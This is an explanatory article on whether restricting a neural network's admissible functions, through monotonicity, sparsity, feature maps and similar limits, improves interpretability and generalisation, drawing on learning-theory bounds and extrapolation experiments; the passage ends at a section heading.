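# Whether restricting a neural network's admissible solutions improves interpretability and generalisation

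## What it means to restrict a network's solutions, and what is claimed for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Restricting the network's solutions means building or training it so that it can represent only some functions, or can compute them only in certain ways. Advocates claim that such restrictions make the network easier to understand and improve its predictions outside its training data.

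Restricted networks are often said to be both easier to interpret and better at generalising. TensorFlow (2020), Google's machine-learning software project, told users of one of its libraries that building in domain knowledge helps a model learn more than it would from the training data alone, and keeps its behaviour under the user's control. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, recommend one kind of restricted network on both grounds. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, found a widespread belief in the literature that interpretability reduces accuracy, but also a growing number of papers that reported no such loss. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off an artefact of how people design models.

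### Why the data do not settle which function a network learns

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called an activation function. One common activation, the ReLU, outputs the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer turns a list of inputs x into σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b the constants and σ the activation. Training measures the network's error on examples with known answers, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the training, not the resulting behaviour.

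A network's admissible solutions, which learning theorists call its hypothesis class, are the functions it can compute given its architecture, its inputs and any hard constraints. For most networks this set is enormous, and the data rule out far too little of it.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the sine curve to show how functions that nearly match on one interval can differ widely outside it. Between −π and π, the standard degree-nine polynomial approximation differs from sin(x) by at most 0.007. At 3π, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. The paper proves that when noise obscures the difference between the two curves on the first interval, no test on data from that interval can reliably tell them apart. Statisticians call the models that fit the available data about equally well the Rashomon set, after the film in which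 witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

The same thing happens in working systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings in six separate runs, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of speech they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that scored best on the first collection scored worst on the second. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) explains that in such cases, usually called *underspecification*, models with equally good validation scores perform very differently on other data.

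A learner needs some basis besides the data for choosing among solutions. Tom Mitchell made this point in 1980 in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, where "bias" means any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from agreement with the training examples. For example, three yes-or-no inputs can occur in eight combinations, and 256 different functions assign a yes or a no to each combination. Once a learner has the right answer for seven of the eight, two functions remain, and they disagree about the last. A learner that admits all 256 functions and favours none can only guess. Goyal and Bengio (2020) apply the same reasoning to neural networks in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, noting that many settings of the weights do equally well on the training points, so any prediction elsewhere rests on an assumption about the solution.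 Researchers still disagree about what form the bias should take.

### Removing functions, removing computations, and merely preferring

A restriction is a hard limit. It can remove functions from the admissible set, or remove ways of computing a function while leaving the function available. A preference, or soft bias, makes some solutions more likely but leaves all the others possible. People often treat these three as the same, although evidence for one may be of little use in judging another.

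Monotone networks are an example of a restriction that removes functions a network could otherwise represent. Suppose a lender requires that the predicted chance of repayment never fall as income rises. The designer can force every weight to be zero or positive and use activation functions that never decrease. Then no layer's output can fall when one of its inputs rises, so the network's output can't either. The network therefore meets the requirement at every income, including incomes far above any in the data.

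A restriction can easily remove more solutions than intended. Sartor and colleagues point out that non-negative weights combined with ReLU activations allow only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so the network could not represent a repayment chance that rises and then levels off. Activations with an upper and a lower limit avoid this problem, but they restrict the network to bounded functions, so it cannot follow a trend beyond the data. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network can represent the full range of monotone functions if it alternates activations that flatten out on the left with activations that flatten out on the right. Three layers between input and output are then enough to fit any monotone set of points.

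Making a network's weights sparse, meaning mostly zero, restricts how it can compute a function. For example, suppose the function returns its first input, x₁, and ignores its second, x₂. One network carries x₁ straight to the output through a single connection. Another computes x₁ + x₂ in one neuron and x₁ − x₂ in a second, then outputs half their sum, which is again x₁. The second network needs six connections, and neither of its intermediate neurons holds x₁. A tight cap on connections rules out the second network but still allows the first, so the function can still be computed. Dziugaite and colleagues distinguish between a function and its representation in their formal model. Their learner searches a set of representations, so one representation of a classifier can count as interpretable while another representation of the same classifier does not.

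Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, capped the number of nonzero weights in transformers, the type of network behind language models. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. In practice this probably also removed some of the functions the networks could learn. With the total number of weights held fixed, counting zeros, sparser models predicted computer code less accurately, which suggests that the cap either excluded useful functions or made them harder to learn.

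A penalty on complexity, by contrast, keeps every solution available but favours simpler ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, fitted by minimising the error plus a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ². When γ is greater than 1, the penalty is heavier on the coefficients of higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, many choices of coefficients fit them, and the penalty favours the line. If later data curve, the model can still use the higher powers to fit them. A model restricted to straight lines would fit the first data set just as well but could not fit the second.

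Wilson concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He argues that designers should allow any function that could describe the data, but favour simple ones. He cites work on molecules in which models with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as models with the symmetry built in, and did clearly better when the data were only approximately symmetric. If that holds generally, accuracy is a much weaker reason to impose hard limits.

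A penalty in the training loss may not constrain a network on inputs far from the data. Designers usually apply a penalty against non-monotone behaviour at the training examples, so, as Sartor and colleagues note, it enforces monotonicity only in the region those examples cover. Barbiero and colleagues make the same point about interpretability, arguing that a loss term encourages a property locally, while a suitable architecture guarantees it for every input. Such guarantees can be weaker in practice. Wilson reports that convolutional networks, which are designed to respond identically to an object wherever it appears in an image, fail to do so exactly because of sampling artefacts, and that some trained networks without the constraint come closer.

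Most of the evidence comes from six families of restriction:

- A feature map is a fixed transformation of the inputs before they reach the network. Replacing x by the pair (sin x, cos x), for example, leaves only functions that repeat every 2π.
- Shape constraints fix the direction or curvature of the output as one input changes, as in the lender's monotone network.
- Symmetry constraints build in equivariance, a guarantee that transforming the input, say by rotating it, transforms the output correspondingly.
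- Sparsity limits the number of connections, so that each neuron exchanges numbers with only a few others.
- A concept bottleneck is a layer meant to pass on only the values of concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour. Information that gets through beyond what those concepts mean is called leakage.
- Sums of one-variable functions have the form f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), so a plot can show everything that each input contributes, but the network cannot represent an effect that depends on two inputs jointly.

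### What counts as generalising, and what counts as understanding

In-distribution generalisation is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Researchers usually measure it by splitting one data set at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Extrapolation, or out-of-distribution generalisation, is accuracy on inputs from outside the range or source of the training data, such as angles beyond π or speech from another collection. The six speech models show that a good score on a random split can reveal little about extrapolation. Goyal and Bengio argue that when the test data may come from a different source, we can conclude nothing about accuracy without an assumption about how the old and new conditions relate. They contrast the equation E = mc², which should hold whatever else changes, with a rule that a country's output grows by five per cent a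 year, which may describe one period well and fail in the next.

Interpretability is harder to define. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word covers several distinct ideas. Three of the senses in use can be tested.

The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability, which is whether a person can work out a model's output for a given input by following the model in a reasonable time. An experimenter can test this by giving people the model and some inputs and scoring their predictions. Simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. Lipton observed that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

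A model can also be interpretable because its parts have stable meanings, so that a description of a part which fits on some inputs goes on fitting on others. Barbiero and colleagues propose a check of this kind for concepts. If a unit stands for size, then enlarging the apple in a picture must raise the unit's value. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the idea down to single weights. That is a demanding standard, because one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. (A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who isolate it, carries out one behaviour.)

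An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a test for this. Using only the explanation, one predicts how much the model's output score will change under an intervention, such as masking a word or altering an internal concept. The explanation passes if the prediction matches the observed change to within a stated tolerance. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits differently. They froze every neuron outside the circuit at its average activity to see whether the behaviour survived, then froze only the neurons in the circuit to see whether the behaviour broke down.

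A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anyone with a calculator can simulate a weighted sum of ten inputs, but nobody can say what the weights mean if the inputs are unnamed. It is more worrying when a model looks readable but its labels are wrong. For example, leakage can make the labels "wing colour" and "beak length" on a concept bottleneck's units false without changing the diagram.

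### Three hypotheses and what would count against them

The interpretability hypothesis is that a restricted network is more interpretable, in at least one of the three senses, than an unrestricted network of similar accuracy on the same task. It fails for a given restriction if people predict the network's outputs no better than those of an unrestricted network, its parts change their meaning on new inputs, and explanations of it predict the effects of interventions no better than explanations of ordinary networks do. A tidier circuit diagram would not change that result, and Gao and colleagues themselves describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability.

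The generalisation hypothesis is that restricting a network's solutions makes its predictions on new data more accurate. It needs to be assessed separately for in-distribution data and for extrapolation. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) gives the intuition that under a monotonicity constraint "there are fewer ways for the model to go wrong". It would count against the hypothesis if an unrestricted network did equally well after comparable training, or if a network with only a preference for the permitted solutions did, since the hard limit would then add no accuracy.

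This second hypothesis is too strong without a further condition. The best function in a smaller set can never beat the best in the larger set that contains it, although training may find it more easily when data are scarce. A restriction that is only partly right can also do worse than none. On an artificial problem with four interacting periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues supplied the correct feature map for only some of the inputs. Error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 with no map. But if the restriction must be correct, the hypothesis becomes little more than the claim that true information helps, which few people would deny. The intermediate version worth testing is that people who know something about a problem can choose restrictions in advance that are right often enough to be worth using.

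According to the shared-cause hypothesis, interpretability and generalisation should improve together because a good restriction removes solutions that are both hard to interpret and wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system called Scientist AI, similarly argues that a theory broken into simple mechanisms, each linking a few variables to their direct causes, would be easier to read than one large network. Such a theory would also probably generalise better, because the same explicit structure keeps the separate factors apart.

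If that is right, readability and accuracy should rise together as an experimenter tightens a single restriction, at least until it starts to exclude the correct solution. Restrictions that reliably improve one without the other would count against the idea, and the sine curve may be one such case. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same network, with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, once on x and once on the pair (sin x, cos x). Average error beyond the training interval was 155.9 per cent with x and 0.3 per cent with the pair, but the five layers after the feature map were as densely connected as before.

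## What learning theory proves about smaller sets of solutions

Learning theory provides the firmest mathematical support for the generalisation hypothesis, but only for in-distribution data. A standard theorem limits how much worse a learned function can do on new examples than on its training examples, and this limit is tighter when the learner has fewer functions to choose from.

### How the number of functions limits the error

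Let H be a finite set of functions that answer yes or no. A function's training error is the share of the n training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. Suppose someone picks one function from H before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, the probability that the function's training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true error is no more than 0.012 above the training error.

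A learner does not pick in advance. It searches H for a function with a low training error, and the search favours functions that did well by luck. The chance that at least one of the |H| functions misleads us by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting that sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

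true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.06 if H contains 2^100 functions and about 0.59 if it contains 2^10,000. So a function from the smaller set that makes no training errors will be wrong on at most about 6 per cent of new examples. For the larger set, the bound on the error rate is about 59 per cent, which is higher than the error rate expected from tossing a coin.

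The bound depends on the logarithm of the size of H, so a restriction has to remove nearly all the functions before the bound changes much. Discarding 99.9 per cent of the 2^10,000 functions leaves the square-root term at 0.59. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to 2^16,000,000 functions. The term is then about 23.5, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. If only a thousand of those weights can be nonzero, roughly the density of the sparsest transformers that Gao and colleagues trained, the term falls to about 0.97 with 10,000 examples and about 0.10 with a million. Even a severe restriction may therefore need a lot of data before this theorem guarantees anything useful.

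Restricting the set may also exclude the best function, a risk the square root term does not include. If that function has a true error of 0.02 and the best remaining one has 0.15, no amount of data will bring the learner's true error below 0.15. The bound is only an upper limit, so a tighter bound for the small set does not prove that a learner using the large set would do worse. Large networks routinely do far better than this bound guarantees.

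### Preferring some functions without excluding the others

The derivation above allowed every function the same chance of misleading us, δ/|H|. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, someone can assign each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and allow h a chance of δP(h). The same steps then give

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

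Statisticians call P a prior. If P(h) = 1/|H| for every function, this is the finite-class bound again. In general, the formula uses the prior of the function the learner ends up with instead of the size of the class, so a function with a prior of 2^−100 gets the same 0.06 as before, even if it belongs to a class of 2^10,000 functions or an infinite list of them.

This theorem is the main formal support for Wilson's argument that designers should use flexible classes with soft preferences. A hard restriction assigns zero prior probability to every function outside the chosen set. Suppose a designer instead spreads half the prior evenly over a favoured set of 2^100 functions and the other half over everything else. The bound for the favoured functions rises only from 0.0601 to 0.0604, and the other functions remain available if the right one lies outside the favoured set.

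Wilson recommends a prior based on compression, in which a function that takes C bits to store gets a prior probability of roughly 2^−C. Even a network with an enormous number of weights then counts as simple if its file compresses well. He reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 per cent for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Complexity measures based on what a class of functions could fit fail here. Convolutional networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, so they score as extremely complex on these measures even when they learn real images well.

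He also compared the two approaches by fitting polynomials to three problems of differing complexity. He used one polynomial with powers up to x², one with powers up to x¹⁵, and one with powers up to x¹⁵ and a heavier penalty on higher powers. On average over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every training size. This is good evidence that a preference can replace a restriction when fitting simple curves, where favouring low powers is sensible.

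However, a preference can also be wrong. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so giving some functions more weight leaves less for others. Wilson relies on the empirical premise that real-world data tend to have short descriptions and that large networks tend to find them. Even with 10,000 examples, keeping the square root in the bound below 0.1 requires the function to have a description of at most 284 bits, or about 35 characters of text.

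The argument is much weaker against hard limits meant to improve interpretability. A preference for some solutions doesn't rule out unreadable ones, and a network whose file compresses well may still be impossible for a person to follow.

### When requiring interpretability costs accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues treat interpretability as a hard constraint and ask how it affects accuracy. They leave the term undefined and assume that someone has judged each candidate in H to be interpretable or not. They call the set of interpretable candidates H_I. It might contain the decision trees below a certain depth, or the image classifiers that rely on regions of the picture that a panel of people would find sensible.

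The true error of a learned function is the sum of two parts. Approximation error is the true error of the best function in the set. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the learner, with limited data, picks a different function. Shrinking the set from H to H_I can never reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error. Estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any function in the set, and that gap cannot grow when the set shrinks. The requirement improves accuracy if estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises.

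For example, suppose the best function in H has an error of 0.05 and the best in the interpretable set, H_I, has an error of 0.08. With little data, estimation error might add 0.10 for H and 0.02 for H_I, so H_I has the lower total error (0.10 versus 0.15). With plenty of data, estimation error might fall to 0.01 for H and 0.002 for H_I, so H has the lower total error (0.06 versus 0.082). If H_I had contained a function as good as the best in H, requiring interpretability would not have increased the total error in either case.

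This explains how some researchers can find a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability while others find none. If H contains a function with almost no error, estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, rather than the usual 1/√n. A restriction that excludes that function may also lose the faster rate, so the smaller set may not even have lower estimation error.

The analysis requires that the choice of H_I not depend on the training data. Training several models and inspecting them before deciding which kind counts as interpretable breaks this condition. The results also hold for any subset, so a set of 2^100 unreadable functions gets the same guarantee as a set of 2^100 readable ones. These theorems therefore don't support the shared-cause hypothesis. They show that a small set can help, which applies to readable sets only when they are small.

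A smaller set of solutions can also be harder to search. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)", over n yes-or-no inputs. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such rules when it must give its answer in the same form. Any such rule can also be written as a long list of conditions joined by "and", each of which joins three inputs or their negations with "or". An efficient algorithm can learn rules in this longer form, although the number of examples it needs grows with n³ instead of n. Requiring the more readable form therefore increases computing time, even though the set of readable rules contains a perfect answer.

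### Whether an accurate simple model exists

The loss in accuracy from this requirement therefore depends largely on whether H_I contains a function nearly as good as the best in H. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that it often does for noisy data in tables, such as loan applications, medical records and bail decisions. The argument rests on the size of the Rashomon set, which *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines as all models whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

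Suppose that every complex model has a simple model within distance d of it, where distance measures how differently two models behave. If ten balls of radius d, each centred on a complex model, fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, then each ball contains a different simple model. These simple models are accurate because they lie inside the Rashomon set, so the set contains at least ten accurate simple models. The more balls the Rashomon set has room for, the more simple models it must contain.

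Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, which ran a competition to explain black-box predictions of loan default. The organisers believed that no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. Across ten test splits, an eight-layer neural network averaged 72.2 per cent accuracy, boosted decision trees 72.3 per cent, and an interpretable model that adds up separate risk scores 73.8 per cent. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between splits, so the three models effectively tied. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72 per cent.

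The models were similarly accurate but relied on inputs to different degrees. Scrambling an external credit score raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 per cent and the additive risk model's by only 1 per cent. An interpretable model from the Rashomon set explains its own predictions, but it may not explain those of an equally accurate black box or the process that produced the data.

The assumption that every complex model has a simple neighbour is reasonable for some classes of model and false for others. Rudin and colleagues defend it for decision trees, where shallow trees can approximate deeper ones that do not overfit. It fails for a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs that outputs yes when an odd number of them are yes. If all combinations are equally likely, any tree that checks only five inputs is right half the time, so no shallow tree approximates this function. Even where a simple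 neighbour exists, it must be accurate enough to accept. If the nearest simple model is five points less accurate and the analyst will tolerate a loss of only one, no ball large enough to reach it fits inside the set of acceptable models, and the argument proves nothing.

The Rashomon set must also be large, and noise appears to be one reason it often is. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, where the ratio is the fraction of models in a class that are nearly as good as the best. Noise makes training performance a less reliable guide to test performance, so models overfit more easily, and analysts who notice this turn to simpler classes. Part of the effect therefore comes from the analyst's choices, and a high ratio in the simplified class is weaker evidence about the complex class they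 started with.

Across 52 public data sets, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) consistently found that as they enlarged a class of trees or polynomials, the best training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio held steady or rose. The error then levelled off and the ratio fell, so the extra functions were mostly bad. They suggest comparing several standard methods. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. The search can still be very hard, because finding the best sparse model is computationally intractable in general for several model types.

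The argument makes a good case against assuming a trade-off on noisy tabular data. Extending it to images or language would require evidence that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones there. The argument also covers only accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, and models that are equally accurate on one source can perform differently on another, as the six speech-recognition runs did.

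### How ordinary networks behave beyond their training data

None of the bounds so far covers extrapolation, because they all assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a ReLU network's output approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, well beyond the training data.

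Let v be a direction, t the distance travelled along it and h a further step. The theorem states that f((t + h)v) − f(tv) approaches β·h as t grows, where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Any finite ReLU network eventually becomes straight along v because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, but the theorem also shows how quickly this happens after training.

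The proof covers networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output, trained to minimise squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, measuring each trained network's output along 5,000 random directions. In over 96 per cent of cases, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the output, which usually began to straighten as soon as the inputs left the training range.

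ReLU networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots, however well they fitted them within the training range. They can extrapolate linear functions, but only with suitable data. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealised regime, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, the network converges to the correct linear function as the number of examples grows. When they restricted some inputs to positive values in training, the networks made much larger errors outside the training range.

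A two-layer network with a squaring activation can represent only quadratic functions, and it extrapolated a quadratic target well. A four-layer network with the same activation can also represent polynomials of higher degree, and it did not extrapolate the target well. The two-layer network did better because its smaller set of functions still contained the right one and excluded many wrong ones that fitted the data.

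As a general remedy, Xu and colleagues propose building the nonlinear steps of a task into the architecture or the inputs, so that the trained parts only have to learn linear steps. Their main example uses a graph neural network. As Jegelka (2022) explains in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, such a network works on points, called nodes, joined by edges. Each node holds a list of numbers and updates it in rounds by combining information from its neighbours. Small trained networks, shared by all the nodes, process that information.

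The task is to find the length of the shortest route between two nodes. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a classical method, repeats one calculation. For each node, it adds each neighbour's distance so far to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest total. If two neighbours are at distances 3 and 7, and their connecting edges have lengths 4 and 1, the totals are 7 and 8, so it keeps 7.

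If the graph network takes the minimum of its neighbours' results, its trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Most graph networks add them instead, so the trained part must approximate the minimum, which is nonlinear. The theorem suggests that this approximation will fail outside the training range.

Xu and colleagues trained both versions on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5, then tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes, some with edge lengths up to 10. The version with the minimum built in extrapolated well and the one that used sums did not, although the difference was much smaller within the training range. Even with the minimum built in, errors rose when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

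The general remedy remains a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues proved it only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node in a graph. Their proof assumes a one-layer network, identical node features and sufficiently varied training graphs. For shortest paths, and for predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, the evidence is experimental. In the gravity task, they kept the architecture but gave the network a precomputed term for the pull between each pair of bodies. The term added no new information, but it left the network only linear steps to learn, and extrapolation improved. The sine and cosine inputs in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment worked for a similar reason.

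The smaller set of solutions does not fully explain these gains. Replacing a sum with a minimum removes some functions, but it also lets the network compute exactly something it could previously only approximate. Extrapolation seems to depend on whether the network can represent the right function and whether training selects it. Training that favours some solutions without excluding others might achieve this too. Wilson argues that networks can extrapolate by learning a suitable internal representation, and gives the example of judging how far a face has turned after training only on quite different angles.

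### Whether a model must match the process behind the data

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution *only* if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Structural equivalence means that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism in a way that preserves the mechanism's relations for every permitted input. For example, a program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a chain of short straight lines fitted to the curve x² is not, however small its error on the training range.

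The opposite test case is the absolute value |x|, which a ReLU network can represent exactly because it consists of two straight lines meeting at zero. If the training range includes the corner, the network extrapolates with essentially no error. For functions with more corners, the training data must include all of them. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but one trained on only three of them will not continue the pattern.

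Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with different activations to fit x² on inputs from −3 to 3. A ReLU network that continues the slope at the edge of that range predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network with sigmoid activations, which flatten at both ends, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, gave about 1,100 and 1,180 at x = ±200, where the true value is 40,000. These measurements suggest that the failure Xu and colleagues proved for ReLU also occurs with at least one smooth activation in current use.

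The paper proves several of its supporting results. If a straight line joins two points on a curve a horizontal distance h apart, its error can reach h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative. For x², even the best possible straight line only halves this error. Using more straight pieces makes the error smaller but never zero. Another proof bounds how much error can build up when one trained component feeds the next. A stage that is exactly right adds no error of its own, but if each of 20 stages adds an error of 0.0001 and can double any error it receives, the total can reach about 105.

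Rocha and colleagues state that the central thesis is not a theorem, but they argue that it predicts the known successes and failures better than a model's size or the amount of data does. If "generalises" means agreeing exactly with the true function on every input, the thesis is close to a definition, since a model that does so already computes the right function. If it means predicting accurately enough to be useful, the word "only" is too strong. They note themselves that a saturating network can stay close to a saturating target without having learned its form. They also describe a graph model that makes useful predictions about entities it has never seen, while still relying on a fitted approximation.

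Rocha and colleagues also restrict the claim that errors grow without limit to networks that predict unbounded quantities and do not use normalisation, which keeps internal values within a fixed scale. They cite work by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. Such networks still fail to follow the true function, but their errors may be much smaller.

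Their thesis also implies that a restriction helps only with the kinds of change in the input that it handles exactly. In one test, the target depended only on distance from a centre, and they compared ordinary networks with networks designed to ignore direction. The constrained networks stayed accurate at new angles, but at new distances their error was 4.88, against 2.42 for the ordinary networks. A correct restriction on one aspect of a problem can therefore fail to improve extrapolation in another, or even make it worse.

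The most useful part of the proposal may be the question of who supplies the right structure. Rocha and colleagues trained models on 1,200 points from the function sin(x² + y²), at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and tested them at distances up to 4. The function stays between −1 and 1, yet the ReLU networks' error was 2.33. Networks with sine activations fitted the training data at least ten times better, but their error at the new distances was still between 1.10 and 1.31. A program that searched through formulas recovered the exact expression, but when the researchers removed sine from its available operations, it returned a wrong formula without warning.

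## Experiments in which the true function is known

A program that lacks the right operation can return a wrong formula without warning, and with real data people may not notice the error. An experimenter who generates the data from a chosen formula can easily catch it by comparing the program's output with the correct answer at any input, including inputs far outside the training range. This comparison can distinguish a correct restriction from a wrong one even when both fit the training data equally well.

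### Why in-range data may not identify the right function

Suppose the data come from one of two known functions and a rule must decide which. The rule sees n examples from the training range, with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each value. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the two functions over that range. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two functions, the rule's chance of choosing correctly is at most

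Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since Φ(0) is one half, no rule can do much better than tossing a coin when ε is small compared with σ/√n.

The proof treats the n values of each function as a point in n-dimensional space. The two points lie about √n · ε apart, and noise moves the observed values away from the true point. The best possible rule picks the point nearer to the observed values. It fails when noise moves them toward the other point by more than half the distance between the two, or about √n · ε / 2, measured along the line joining them.

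The sine curve and its degree-nine polynomial have a root-mean-square difference (ε) of 0.0016 between −π and π. With 1,000 examples and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, even the best method could identify which function produced the data only about 60 per cent of the time, if both were equally likely beforehand. Raising that limit to 95 per cent would take about 42,000 examples.

The theorem holds for every way of choosing a model from data in the training range and for any set of admissible functions that contains both candidates. Removing any functions tightens the finite-class bound, but here a restriction helps only if it removes the wrong candidate, and the data can't show which candidate is wrong.

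Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their sine experiments have too little noise for the theorem to set a useful limit, but choosing a model from in-range data still went wrong fairly often. In each of 300 trials, they fitted four models to 200 slightly noisy points of the sine curve between −π and 0. One model used sin x and cos x, two used polynomials of degree seven and nine, and one used x alone. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to test a model fitted to the rest, chose the sine and cosine model 244 times and a polynomial 56 times. When the researchers instead scored the models on points between 0 and π, just outside the training range, the sine and cosine model scored best every time.

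### The sine curve under right and wrong restrictions

In the main sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained the models on 128 noise-free points between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. They report the average absolute error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicts zero scores 100 per cent. Inside the training range, the network on raw x and the network on (sin x, cos x) both had an error of 0.3 per cent. Outside it, the network on (sin x, cos x) still had an error of 0.3 per cent, but the error of the network on raw x rose to 155.9 per cent, worse than always predicting zero. The output of the network on raw x levels off there, whereas a ReLU network's would approach a straight line.

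The feature map works because it places every input on a circle. An angle of 2.5π maps to the same point as π/2, which the training data already covers, so a new value of x gives the trained layers an input they were trained on.

A wrong restriction led to much larger errors outside the range than no restriction. The researchers also used SINDy, a method that fits a sum of terms from a fixed list and discards those with small coefficients. Given powers of x up to the ninth, it found an easily read five-term formula whose error inside the range rounded to zero. Outside the range, the formula's error exceeded 9,999 per cent, much worse than the unrestricted network's.

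When the data came from the degree-nine polynomial, the same polynomial method was exactly right, while a model restricted to periodic functions had an error of about 99.8 per cent outside the range. This restriction had therefore helped only because the experimenter chose a periodic target.

### A power law that resembles an exponential

The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues generated 150 noisy points from each function between 1 and 2, and tested models between 2 and 10.

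Taking logarithms turns each function into a straight line. For the power law, log y = 2 log x, so a linear fit of log y to log x can represent any power law but no exponential that grows or shrinks. For the exponential, log y = (x − 1) log 4, so a linear fit of log y to x can represent any exponential but no power law except a constant. The average errors outside the training range were:

| True function | Restricted to power laws | Restricted to exponentials | Network on raw x |
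|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 85.1% |
| 4^(x−1) | 99.8% | 12.8% | 100.0% |

Within the training range, all six errors were between 1.0 and 3.2 per cent. The right restriction fitted slightly better than the wrong one there, but no one could have predicted from those errors that one would exceed 9,999 per cent outside the range. The size of the error also depended on which wrong restriction was used. An exponential fitted to a power law grows far too fast, while a power law fitted to an exponential falls so far short that its error is about as large as the network's.

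### Why correct features are not enough

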